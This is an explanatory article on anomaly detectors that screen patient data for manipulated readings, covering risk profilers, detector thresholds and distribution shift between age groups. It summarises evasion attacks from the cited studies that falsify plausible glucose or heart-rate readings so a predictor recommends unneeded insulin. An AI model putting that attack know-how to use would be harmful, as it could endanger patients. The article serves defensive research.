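# Patient risk profilers and anomaly detectors trained on one age group and used on another: distribution shift, concept drift and how to correct for them

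## How anomaly detectors screen patient data

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal readings look like and flags readings that do not fit. Engineers use such models to find intrusions and faults in factories, power plants and data centres. In medicine, they can check a patient's measurements as they arrive, before another model acts on them. Many detectors are static, meaning that developers train them once on stored data and do not update them during use. A static detector therefore compares every new patient's readings with what was normal for its training patients, even if those patients were older adults and the new patient is a child.

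People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to keep their blood glucose down, and software can help them choose the dose. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading by Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone. The app passes the reading to a cloud server, where an anomaly detector checks it. If the detector accepts the reading, a neural network uses it to predict the patient's future glucose. The app turns the prediction into a recommended insulin dose, the patient approves the dose, and a pump delivers it. The follow-up paper, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), adds a branch for flagged readings, in which the patient may review the reading and the sensor may measure again.

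The predictor forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent glucose readings, meals and insulin doses. An earlier paper from the group, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024), gives the normal glucose range as 80 to 125 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Glucose is too low (hypoglycaemia) below about 70 to 80, and too high (hyperglycaemia) above 125 while fasting or above 180 two hours after a meal. The published prediction model that the group used has a typical error of 18.2 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 31.7 at 60, so the hour-ahead forecast can miss by more than half the width of the normal range even without an attack.

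### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes the input to a model in use so that the model gives a wrong output. Unlike poisoning, which corrupts the data or the model during training, it leaves both unchanged. The change to the input is often very small, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In the textbook case, an image classifier changes its answer although a person sees no difference in the image.

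Altered glucose readings are disguised differently, because they only need to be values that a living patient could have. In a 2024 case study, Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attacker who raises the sensor's readings, within the range that real patients had reached, until the model predicts high glucose for someone whose glucose is normal or low. A system that acts on this forecast recommends insulin the patient does not need, which makes their glucose drop sharply and may lead to a coma or death. On stored records from six people with type 1 diabetes, the simulated attack succeeded on up to 100% of readings in some cases. No patient took part, and the study attacked a published stand-in model rather than a product on sale, because the makers of commercial apps keep their algorithms confidential.

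The predictor itself can be hardened, for instance by adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct answers to the training data. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A detector that screens data before it reaches the predictor leaves the predictor unchanged, and Elnawawy and colleagues describe such detectors in *ROAST* as independent sanity checkers. A simple alarm limit on glucose could not reliably identify falsified values, since each one is possible on its own. A detector that tracks several signals together over time has at least a chance of detecting that the glucose values do not match the rest.

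A detector's chance of catching manipulated inputs depends on the attacker. NIST warns that detecting such inputs is as hard as building a model that withstands them, and notes that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods. The attacker in *ROAST* does not know that a detector exists and does not try to evade it, so results from this line of work apply to attackers who are easier to detect.

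### Scores, thresholds and three detectors

The detector is meant to catch falsified readings, so a glucose of 250 mg/dL, which a doctor would call abnormal, counts as normal if the patient's body really produced it. The detector's training data include genuine highs and lows.

Detectors of this kind compute a score, a single number for how badly a reading fits the training data, and compare it with a threshold. Readings that score below the threshold fall within the detector's normal region. A common way to set the threshold is to choose what share of the training readings may fall outside that region. For example, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores leaves out 5% of them. A stricter threshold catches more manipulated readings but also flags more genuine ones. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a manual page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, uses the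 term "novelty detection" only when the training data contain no anomalies. Three methods recur in the work on glucose, and they compute the score in quite different ways.

In training, the k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) does little more than store the readings. Each reading is a point with several coordinates, such as glucose, insulin, carbohydrates and heart rate. For a new point, the method finds the k closest stored points. *MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that uses the average distance to those points as the score. A glucose reading of 210 mg/dL will have many close neighbours if the patient has just eaten, but may have none if the patient has recently taken insulin and has not eaten.

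The label "kNN" covers more than one procedure, though. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues used a scikit-learn classifier that gives each new example the most common label among its seven nearest labelled examples. Unlike a method that measures distance to normal readings, this classifier needs labelled examples of every class it is to recognise. For *ROAST* they switched to an outlier-detection library, again with seven neighbours, so the kNN results of the two papers are not strictly comparable.

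A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) replaces the stored cloud of points with a boundary around it. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set up the problem as follows. Normal readings come from some unknown probability distribution P. The developer picks a number ν between 0 and 1, and the method looks for a simple region S such that a new reading from P falls outside S with probability no greater than ν. It does so by fitting a function that is positive inside S and negative outside, usually written

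f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

Here the xᵢ are training readings, k is a kernel (a measure of how similar two readings are), the αᵢ are weights and ρ is an offset that sets the boundary's position. Most of the weights can be zero, in which case a small subset of the training readings determines the boundary.

scikit-learn glosses ν as the probability of finding a new but regular observation outside the boundary. In other words, the developer chooses the rate of false alarms in advance. Both glucose papers set ν to 0.5, which on that reading would reject about half of all normal readings. In *ROAST* the choice had a reason: manipulated readings made up half of the training set in most of the experiments, and Elnawawy and colleagues kept the value for the comparison runs on normal data alone so that the settings would not differ. No one could live with a glucose monitor tuned that way.

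MAD-GAN, the third method, scores stretches of time. Li and colleagues built it for water-treatment and water-distribution plants, and the glucose researchers borrowed it. Its core is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator G turns random numbers z into artificial time series. The discriminator D receives real and artificial series and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training pursues

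min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real series and E stands for the average. The discriminator improves at telling the two apart, and the generator improves at producing series that pass for real. Li and colleagues assume that all the training data are normal, so a well-trained generator amounts to a model of normal behaviour.

To check new data, the method cuts them into short overlapping windows; in *Learning from the Good Ones* a window holds twelve steps of four signals, or about an hour. For each window it searches for the random input z whose artificial series comes closest to the real one. If the generator can produce a near copy, the window resembles the training data. If even the best copy is off, a large residual remains. The anomaly loss combines this residual with the discriminator's output,

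L = λ · residual + (1 − λ) · D(x)

with λ setting the balance between them. The score for a given moment is the average of L over all the windows that contain it, and a preset threshold again decides which moments to flag.

### What the two errors cost

A detector can miss a manipulated reading or flag a genuine one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 readings, about three and a half days of monitoring, an attacker falsifies 50.

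| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated readings | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal readings | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of manipulated readings that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged readings that are manipulated, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that the detector flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. That rate produces about 27 false alarms a day, which is hard to tolerate.

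Unlike the other two measures, precision also depends on how common attacks are. If the attacker falsifies only 5 readings in 1,000 and the detector performs as before, it flags about 4 of them along with about 100 normal ones, and precision falls to roughly 4%. Precision measured in an experiment with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision for a patient who is not attacked on most days.

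Li and colleagues tested MAD-GAN on a water-treatment testbed and found a large trade-off between recall and precision. When they selected the results with the best recall, MAD-GAN caught 99.98% of the anomalous points at a precision of 12.20%, or about seven false alarms for each true one. When they selected for precision, it reached 99.99%, but recall fell to 54.80%. They judged false alarms tolerable as long as the system caught the intrusions, which is reasonable for a water plant with operators on duty.

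Missed attacks and false alarms are harder to balance when the detector screens a patient's data. If the detector misses a manipulated reading, the predictor uses it and the recommended dose can be wrong. The patient still has to approve that dose, but a plausible false reading may look reasonable to someone in a hurry or without medical training, and no clinician is watching at home. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues therefore rank missed attacks as the worse error and try to raise recall without losing much precision.

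False alarms do harm more slowly. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues cite hospital research linking frequent needless alarms with slower responses to later alerts that need action. The research found an association among hospital staff, and it is only a plausible guess that people at home react the same way. False alarms also do more direct harm, because flagged readings do not reach the predictor. A detector that rejects too many genuine readings therefore leaves the patient without the system's advice.

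All of these rates depend on both the detector and the population. kNN measures distance to readings from the training patients. The guarantee for ν covers only new readings from the distribution P that supplied the training data. MAD-GAN's generator learns to imitate only the training patients' series. Each method therefore assumes that the patients who use the system resemble the patients whose data trained it. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues list this assumption among the threats to the validity of their results.

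Both papers test their detectors on data from the same source as the training data. *ROAST* uses roughly the first 80% of the samples in time for training and the rest for testing. The 2025 experiments include patients the detector had not seen in training, but they come from the same twelve-person dataset. In the 2025 paper, Elnawawy and colleagues note as a limitation that a risk profiler, the procedure that picks which patients the detector learns from, may fail on young patients if its own data came from older ones, but they did not test this. Neither paper measures how recall and the false-alarm rate change when a detector fitted to older adults screens readings from a younger adult or a child.

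## How a static risk profiler is built and tested

The same attack affects some patients far more than others. In the 2024 case study, Elnawawy and colleagues ran one simulated attack on the glucose records of six people. When the false readings had to exceed 125 mg/dL, the fasting limit, the model predicted high glucose at 100% of the moments when patient 5's glucose was actually normal, but at only 67.4% of such moments for patient 2. When the false readings had to exceed 180 mg/dL, the limit after a meal, the rates were 97.9% for patient 5 and 44.2% for patient 2.

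At the time, the group suspected that some patients' richer histories had made the prediction model harder to fool. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues instead look for the explanation in the patients' physiology, and they use the difference between patients to choose the detector's training data. They argue that patients who resist the attack better represent normal readings, so a detector trained only on their data should miss fewer attacks. The risk profiler that identifies these patients is static, as are the detectors.

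### Scoring the attack

The profiler starts by attacking the prediction model. URET (Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit) takes real readings and searches for a sequence of permitted changes, such as raising or replacing a glucose value, that misleads the model. It may change only glucose, and the new values must lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The upper limit is 499 because that is the highest value in the data.

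For each moment t, the researchers then compare the forecast from genuine readings with the forecast under attack:

R(t) = S × Z(t), where Z(t) = (y(t) − f(x(t)))²

Here y(t) is the forecast without the attack, f(x(t)) is the forecast with it, and S is a severity coefficient. Squaring the difference gives large errors extra weight. The coefficient depends on how the attack changes the patient's apparent state:

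| Forecast without attack | Forecast with attack | S |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 64 |
| Normal | High | 32 |
| Low | Normal | 16 |
| High | Low | 8 |
| High | Normal | 4 |
| Normal | Low | 2 |

Suppose the attack moves a forecast from 90 to 210 mg/dL. The patient appears to go from normal to high, so S is 32. The difference is 120, its square is 14,400, and the risk is 32 × 14,400 = 460,800. For the reverse change, from 210 to 90, S is only 4, so the risk is 4 × 14,400 = 57,600. If the true forecast is 65, which is low, and the attack raises it to 210, S is 64 and the risk is 64 × 21,025 = 1,345,600. These values have no clinical meaning of their own and are useful only for comparing moments and patients.

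The order of the coefficients makes medical sense, since a falsely high forecast for someone with low glucose leads to an insulin dose when insulin is most dangerous. Their sizes are harder to justify. Elnawawy and colleagues had no specialists to consult and chose powers of two because the harm from such errors does not grow linearly. They list the choice as a threat to validity, since other coefficients might give different risk profiles, and leave a sensitivity analysis to future work.

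### Grouping the patients

A patient's risk profile is the series of that patient's scores in order of time. The researchers grouped the profiles with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each patient in a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produces a tree showing how far apart the groups were at each merger. They built one tree for the six patients whose data came out in 2018 and another for the six from 2020, and cut each tree into two groups.

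A tree shows which patients belong together but not which group is safer, so Elnawawy and colleagues compared the groups with the attack's success rates. Patient 5 from 2018 and patients 1 and 2 from 2020 tended to have the lowest rates, so they became the "less vulnerable" group. The other nine patients became the "more vulnerable" group.

The groups do not perfectly match the success rates. In the 2024 study, patient 3 was the hardest to push from low to high glucose, which is the error with the largest coefficient. After a meal, the attack succeeded in only 28.0% of cases. But if both papers number the 2020 patients in the same way, the clustering put patient 3 in the more vulnerable group.

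Two of the three selected patients also had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings among the twelve. Patient 2 of the 2018 group was at the low end, with glucose that often exceeded 130 mg/dL without any attack. A detector trained on many genuine high readings is more likely to accept a false one. A kNN detector trained on all twelve patients missed a larger share of the false readings in this patient's record than in the record of the selected patient from the 2018 group.

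Leaving out patients with many genuine highs makes the detector's normal region smaller, so more false highs fall outside it, but more genuine highs may too. The profiler is therefore at least partly picking people with steady glucose, and the detector may flag less steady glucose as anomalous.

### The test on twelve patients

Elnawawy and colleagues trained each of their three detectors on four sets of patients: the three less vulnerable, the nine more vulnerable, all twelve, and three chosen at random. They repeated the random draw ten times and averaged the results, to check whether any three patients would do as well as the three less vulnerable ones. The data came from OhioT1DM, a public dataset that covers eight weeks for each person.

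All three detectors had their highest recall when trained on the less vulnerable patients, although MAD-GAN had equally high recall when trained on all twelve. The changes relative to indiscriminate training were as follows.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | up 27.5% | down 5% | up 7.3% |
| One-class SVM | up 16.8% | up 7.5% | up 10.9% |
| MAD-GAN | unchanged at 1 | about the same | not reported as a change |

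The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The percentages are relative, so a recall of 0.60 that rises by 27.5% becomes 0.765. MAD-GAN caught every attack when trained on all twelve patients, so its recall could not improve, but it needed only a quarter of that training data to catch them all.

The random draws make it unlikely that a smaller training set explains the gains. However, the test covered only one dataset and one attack, with twelve patients to choose from. It also used the same attack to select the patients and to evaluate the detectors, so the selection might help only against that attack.

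### What ROAST changes

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues replace the hand-made severity table. They compute

R(t) = Σ Sᵢ · Zᵢ(t), with Sᵢ = |βᵢ|

where the sum runs over the vital signs that the attacker alters. Zᵢ is now the squared difference between the false reading and the original one, so it measures the change to the model's input and no longer the change to its forecast. The weight Sᵢ comes from a regression that estimates how strongly the vital sign goes together with the outcome, with the sign removed. For glucose the weight is 10.78, and a reading that the attacker raises from 90 to 210 scores 10.78 × 14,400 = 155,232.

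This removes the arbitrary coefficients, but also most of the score's clinical meaning. In every experiment the attacker alters a single vital sign, so all patients in a dataset share the same weight, and their scores differ only in how far the attack moved their readings. A change from low to high glucose counts the same as an equally large change from high to low. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore describe the score as an empirical proxy for the attack's impact and say that it has no clinical calibration.

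The clustering now uses dynamic time warping, which compares two series by stretching or compressing time so that similar shapes line up. If two patients eat breakfast at different times, an attack might produce a peak in one patient's profile at 7:30 and a similar peak in the other's at 8:15. Dynamic time warping would match the peaks, whereas a point-by-point comparison would find two large differences. The researchers then label the groups by a fixed rule. They average each patient's scores over time and label the group with the lower median as less vulnerable. On OhioT1DM, the new procedure selects the same three patients as the old one.

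Training on normal readings from a few patients can make the normal region so small that the detector rejects many genuine readings. ROAST therefore also uses outlier exposure, which adds attacked versions of the selected patients' data to the training set, one for each normal sample. These false but plausible readings lie close to the normal ones, and the researchers expect them to help the detector draw a better boundary.

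### Results on three datasets

Besides OhioT1DM, the tests use two collections of intensive-care records. In the MIMIC tests, the model predicts death and the attacker falsifies the pacemaker rate. In the PhysioNet CinC tests, the model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the attacker falsifies the heart rate. The profiler selected 889 of 13,000 patients in MIMIC and 11,299 of 40,336 in PhysioNet CinC.

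The URET attack works without access to the model's internals, while the other three (FGSM, PGD and C&W) use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each input would affect the output. FGSM takes one step in the most damaging direction, PGD takes several smaller ones, and C&W searches for a small change that still does damage. Some tests also included two more detectors. Deep SVDD is a neural network that maps normal readings close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. An LSTM autoencoder compresses and rebuilds a short series and uses the rebuilding error as its score.

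ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% under URET and 3.93% under FGSM, compared with indiscriminate training on normal data. Each average covers nine combinations of a dataset and one of the three original detectors. The URET gains were very uneven. Recall rose by 89.8% for the one-class SVM on MIMIC and by 27.8% for kNN on OhioT1DM. If the average weights all nine combinations equally, these two account for about four fifths of it, and the other seven gained about 4% on average.

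The gain on MIMIC comes from an unusually easy task. The false pacemaker rates under URET are between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest genuine rate in the data is 130. An alarm limit of 140 would catch every false rate without a detector or a risk profiler, but no such limit would work for glucose.

Elnawawy and colleagues also observe that the further apart a dataset's two patient groups were, the more recall rose. With only three datasets, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence.

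On average, ROAST's patient selection reduced the number of patients used for training by 80.1% and the time to train a detector by 88.3%, not counting the time spent on profiling. On PhysioNet CinC, training the one-class SVM took about 70 minutes instead of 15 hours.

The researchers then tested whether the patient selection works only against the attack used to make it. They profiled the patients with each of the four attacks and tested all five detectors against each attack. Average recall was about 0.73 when profiling and testing used the same attack and about 0.71 when they used different ones. This largely resolves the concern about circularity in the 2025 experiment. PGD was the exception to the general gain. ROAST's recall against it was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for detectors trained on all patients and added attacks.

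Under URET, precision fell in only one of the nine combinations, kNN on OhioT1DM, by 4.97%. The loss in 2025 was almost the same, at 5%, so outlier exposure, which was meant to protect precision, did not visibly help. Under FGSM, kNN's precision fell from 0.6005 before selection to 0.3932 after it, which means the share of flagged readings that were real attacks dropped from about three in five to about two in five.

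### A threshold at the median

The usefulness of these detectors depends on their thresholds. For kNN and Deep SVDD, a parameter called contamination sets the threshold based on the expected share of anomalies in the training data. The researchers set it to 0.5, which puts the threshold at the median training score. Each detector therefore flags the higher-scoring half of its own training data, regardless of how many anomalies the data contain. The researchers also gave the LSTM autoencoder a median threshold, and setting the one-class SVM's ν to 0.5 has a similar effect.

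If half the training samples were attacks and every attack scored higher than every normal reading, a threshold at the median score would separate them perfectly. With only normal training data, about 144 of the 288 daily readings from a new patient who closely resembled the training patients would trigger false alarms.

The headline comparison therefore changes several things at once. The baseline detector learns from normal readings of all patients, while ROAST's detector learns from fewer patients, with added attacks, and its median threshold falls in a different place among the normal readings. Elnawawy and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, against a detector that learns from all patients and added attacks, and training on the selected patients still gave higher recall under URET. That result is better evidence for selection than the average of 16.2%.

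Precision needs similar care. Under FGSM, the one-class SVM's precision rose from 0.5365 to 0.5392, and whether 0.54 is good depends on the share of attacks in the test data. If π is that share, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The training sets with outlier exposure contain equal numbers of normal and attacked samples. If the test data have the same mix, a detector that flags readings at random has a precision of 0.50, so 0.54 is barely better than chance. At a precision of 0.54, the false-alarm rate is about 85% of the recall, so a detector that caught 90% of the attacks would also flag about 77% of the normal readings. On a day with few attacks, with only 5 false readings in 1,000, the same detector's precision would be about 0.6%.

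If half the test readings were attacked, kNN's precision of 0.3932 would also be worse than chance, because it would flag normal readings more often than attacked ones. If a tenth were attacked, random flagging would have a precision of 0.10, and both detectors would look much better by comparison.

MAD-GAN is the exception, with a precision of 0.9996 under FGSM both before and after selection. For the other two detectors, the experiments can show whether one training set works better than another, but the settings are far from what a patient could use.

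### The claim about older and younger patients

The claim about age comes from the limitations section of *Learning from the Good Ones*, where Elnawawy and colleagues write that their framework assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, and so does not account for concept drift. They give the example that "a risk profiler trained on senior patients' data may fail with young ones".

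The researchers report no experiment to support this statement. They did not divide their patients by age, and they do not say at what age a patient counts as senior or young. A separate limitation is that a patient's risk can change after the profiler has classified them. For example, someone may recover and move from high to low risk.

The sentence also does not specify what would fail. The profiler has no rule for placing a newcomer, because it forms its groups by comparing patients who are already in the data. For a young newcomer, the operator would have to run the procedure again or rely on the detector trained on older patients' data. In the second case, the failure would be missed attacks or false alarms.

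An appendix to the same paper describes a process that regularly reassesses patients and updates the training data, adding patients who have become more resistant and removing those who have become less so. This process might deal with change, but Elnawawy and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments used the static profiler described in the limitations section.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues keep the same-distribution assumption. They call distribution shift a general problem for anomaly detectors and say that ROAST does not make detectors more sensitive to it. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect. Average recall did not fall for patients left out of training, but those patients came from the same datasets as the patients selected for it. They also accept that the static profiler may need periodic updates, each of which requires simulating the attack again.

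The 80/20 split in time allows for short-term change, but they explain that the datasets are too short for a meaningful test of slower changes, such as those that follow recovery or a new treatment. Marling and Bunescu (2020), in *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction*, list between 2,352 and 2,884 test readings per person, or eight to ten days' worth, which is too short to observe a patient growing older. Comparing age groups requires enough patients of each age, but not long records.

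### The ages of the twelve patients

OhioT1DM does not have enough. Marling and Bunescu give each person's age as a twenty-year band:

| Age band | Patients released in 2018 | Patients released in 2020 | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 0 | 3 | Medtronic 630G |
| 40–60 | 6 | 2 | Medtronic 530G |
| 60–80 | 0 | 1 | Medtronic 530G |

The dataset contains no children and only one person in the oldest age band. A detector trained on its "older adults" would learn from a single patient, and no one could separate that patient's habits from the effects of age. The three patients the profiler selected were not an older group. The one from the 2018 release must have been between 40 and 60, as all six patients in that release were, and at most one of the other two can have been in the oldest band.

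Researchers could still compare the three youngest adults with the eight patients in the middle band. However, they could not attribute a large drop in recall or a jump in false alarms to age, because the patients' equipment might have caused it. The three youngest adults are the only patients with the newer pump. The sensor bands also differ, and only the 2018 patients, all of them in the middle band, have heart-rate data.

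*DiaData*, a larger collection, is a better starting point. It combines glucose data from 13 datasets of people with type 1 diabetes and gives age and sex for 1,306 people, although some ages are midpoints of a range. It has glucose readings for these people but not insulin doses or meals, so a test would need a detector that works from glucose alone. Researchers would also have to check that any difference between age groups did not come from differences between the 13 datasets.

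## What kind of change a new age group is

In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues call the move from senior to young patients "concept drift". In the next limitation, they call a patient's recovery a "dataset shift". The matching passage in their *ROAST* paper uses "distribution shifts" instead.

The names matter because they suggest different remedies. A developer may be able to reuse the old data with different weights if only the mix of patients has changed, but needs new data or an additional input if the same reading now means something else. Researchers do not use the names consistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found at least six other names for dataset shift alone and called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field".

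### Four definitions

Let X be a reading and Y its label, which is either normal or manipulated. P(X) describes how often each reading occurs, and P(Y) gives the shares of normal and manipulated readings. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a reading of a given value. P(X|Y) describes how often each value occurs among readings with a given label, for example among the normal ones. The joint distribution P(X, Y) contains all of this information, because

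P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between training and use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommend calling it "dataset shift", a term that first appeared in Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Four narrower terms describe which part of the distribution changes.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital saves space by deleting most stored heart rates below 80. High readings become more common in the data, but a reading of 100 is as likely to be false as before, because the hospital deletes readings by their value alone.
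- **Prior shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Attacks become more common, for instance, but the false readings look as they always did.
- **Concept drift, in the narrow sense:** P(Y|X) changes, so the same reading calls for a different answer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer the name "concept shift".
- **Subpopulation shift:** the share of each patient group changes and each group stays as it was. If A is the group, then P(X, Y) = Σ P(A) · P(X, Y|A), and only P(A) changes.

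These categories overlap. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, start from Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

If attacks become more common, P(Y) changes, and P(Y|X) generally changes with it. A prior shift can therefore also be a concept drift in the narrow sense.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues try to separate the categories by asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so the label determines the input. In credit-card fraud, as they see it, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the input determines the label. They allow covariate shift only where the input determines the label, and prior shift only where the label determines the input. A manipulated reading is more like a disease than like their fraud example, because the attacker's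 interference produces the value. Applied strictly, their scheme implies that a detector of manipulated readings would never encounter covariate shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) has no such restriction and distinguishes only between changes in P(X), in P(Y|X) and in both.

### One heart rate in two populations

To illustrate the effect of age, suppose that resting heart rates follow a bell curve in both older adults and children, with a mean of 70 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 10 for older adults, and a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 12 for children. In both groups, an attacker falsifies 5% of the readings, and the false readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

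The probability that a reading of 100 is false depends on how many false and how many genuine readings occur near that value. The height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ at the value x is

1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Multiplying each height by the share of readings it describes gives the following.

| At a reading of 100 | Older adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the curve for false readings | 0.0399 | 0.0399 |
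| Height of the curve for normal readings | 0.00044 | 0.0305 |
| False readings, × 0.05 | 0.00199 | 0.00199 |
| Normal readings, × 0.95 | 0.00042 | 0.0290 |
| Probability that the reading is false | 83% | 6% |

The last row is the false readings divided by the sum of the false and normal ones. For older adults this is 0.00199 / (0.00199 + 0.00042), or about 83%. For children it is 0.00199 / (0.00199 + 0.0290), or about 6%. The shares differ because a rate of 100 is three standard deviations above the older adults' mean, where genuine readings are rare, but less than half a standard deviation above the children's mean, where they are common.

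If a hospital moves a detector from the older adults to the children, and the detector receives only heart rates, P(Y|X) changes. The input is still 100, but the right answer goes from "probably false" to "probably genuine". If the detector also receives the patient's age, the relation it needs stays the same. P(Y|X, age) is 83% for an older adult and 6% for a child, both before and after the move, and only the mix of ages has shifted. The two descriptions are connected by

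P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, age) · P(age|X)

where the sum runs over the age groups. A new age group can therefore be a concept drift for one detector and a subpopulation shift for another, depending on whether the developers included age among the inputs.

Including age is not enough if the training data contain no children. The correct probability for a child is still 6%, but the detector has no data from which to estimate it. The patient's age would then show only that the detector was not trained on such patients.

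The example also assumes that the children in the training data resemble those the model is later used on, and that the attacker sends the same false readings to everyone. An attacker who wanted a child's heart rate to look alarming would choose higher values than for an adult, but the argument would still hold as long as the attacker treated children the same way during training and use.

A pure prior shift would leave all three bell curves unchanged. If the attacker falsified 20% of the older adults' readings instead of 5%, the probability that a reading of 100 is false would rise from 83% to 96%.

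Moreno-Torres and colleagues would classify the move to the children's ward as concept shift if the label determines the reading, because P(Y) stays at 5% while P(X|Y) changes for the normal readings. If the reading determined the label, the same numbers would mean that both P(X) and P(Y|X) had changed, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve at the time. That judgment is reasonable when nothing is known about the cause of the change, but here the cause is age, which a hospital normally has on file.

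### Five harder cases

Real changes also differ in how they unfold. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes three patterns. In abrupt drift, the data switch at once from one distribution to another. In gradual drift, both distributions coexist for a while, with a growing share of readings coming from the new one. In incremental drift, a single distribution keeps changing.

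| Case | Does it involve time? | Is it reversible? | Would a record of age resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector moves to a children's ward | No, only a change of place | Yes | Yes, if the training data include children |
| A ward slowly admits younger patients | Yes, gradual | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| One patient ages | Yes, incremental | No | Largely, if the record stays current |
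| One patient recovers | Yes, usually incremental | Yes, by relapse | No |
| A ward gets a new sensor | Yes, abrupt | Yes | No |

Moving the detector to the children's ward changes neither group of patients. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) proves that data drift exactly when they depend statistically on time, so that the date of a reading carries information about its value. By this test, neither ward has drift. Only the sequence of readings that the detector receives has drift, because it changes abruptly on the day of the move. Although its definition is based on time, the paper also refers to "differences or drift" between data from different locations, so the word can also describe the difference between the two wards.

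If a ward for older adults slowly admits children, the probability that a reading of 100 is false changes faster than the mix of patients. It falls from 83% to 38% when one patient in ten is a child, and to 12% when half are. The early drop is so large because older adults rarely reach 100, so children supply about 59% of the readings at that value even when they are only a tenth of the patients. This is a subpopulation shift, because no patient's body has changed, and it unfolds as gradual drift. The probabilities return to their old values if admissions return to their old pattern.

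A patient growing older is the case closest to the everyday meaning of "drift". A child's resting heart rate, for example, falls slowly on the way to adulthood. But *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses "concept drift" only for changes that no one can foresee, and gives hotter summers and cooler winters as examples of changes that don't qualify. By that standard, growing older isn't concept drift either. A detector that receives the patient's current age can account for the change, provided the patient develops roughly as others of that age do.

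Whether a record gives a patient's age or birth year matters here. For the master's thesis *Exposome Data Drift*, Brosten (2023) trained models of diabetes risk on people whom UK Biobank, a large British health study, assessed between 2006 and 2010. On people assessed in 2012 and 2013, recall was 15% lower. Brosten's tests found changes in both the distribution of birth year and its contribution to the predictions. Someone born in 1950 turned 58 in 2008 and 63 in 2013, but a model that receives only the birth year may treat that person as the same age in both years. This may have contributed to the lower recall, but Brosten did not isolate the cause.

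**The recovering patient.** Suppose an older adult has a mean resting heart rate of 85 during an illness and 70 after recovery, with a standard deviation of 10 in both periods. With the same attack as before, the probability that a reading of 100 is false is 14% during the illness and 83% afterwards. The patient's age is practically the same, so P(Y|X, age) has changed for a reason that a record of the illness could capture but a record of age cannot. Recovery may also make the risk profiler's grouping out of date, as Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge.

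**The new sensor.** Gama and colleagues give replacing a sensor with one that is calibrated differently as an example of sudden drift, and a slowly wearing sensor as an example of incremental drift. Suppose a new heart-rate sensor reads 10 beats too high and the attacker changes readings only after they leave the sensor. The older adults' normal readings now average 80, while the false ones still average 100. The probability that a reading of 100 is false drops from 83% to 28%, although neither the patients nor the attacker has changed. The hospital can undo this by recalibrating the sensor itself or going back to the old one. Subtracting 10 from each reading that arrives would not help, because it would lower the false readings as much as the genuine ones.

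In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change for glucose. Their model predicts whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have low glucose within the next hour. They shifted all sensor readings up or down by as much as 20 mg/dL but left the labels unchanged. With readings 20 mg/dL too high, the model ranked risky and safe moments about as well as before, but at a fixed threshold it missed many more episodes of low glucose. They classify the sensor error as concept drift that calls for retraining.

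Leung and colleagues classify changes in patients' behaviour differently. When a patient's glucose follows a pattern already in the training data, such as a long stretch of high values, they call it data drift, not concept drift. A change to younger adults would count as data drift if the training data included similar people. It is less clear how they would classify a change to children, since they trained their model only on adults.

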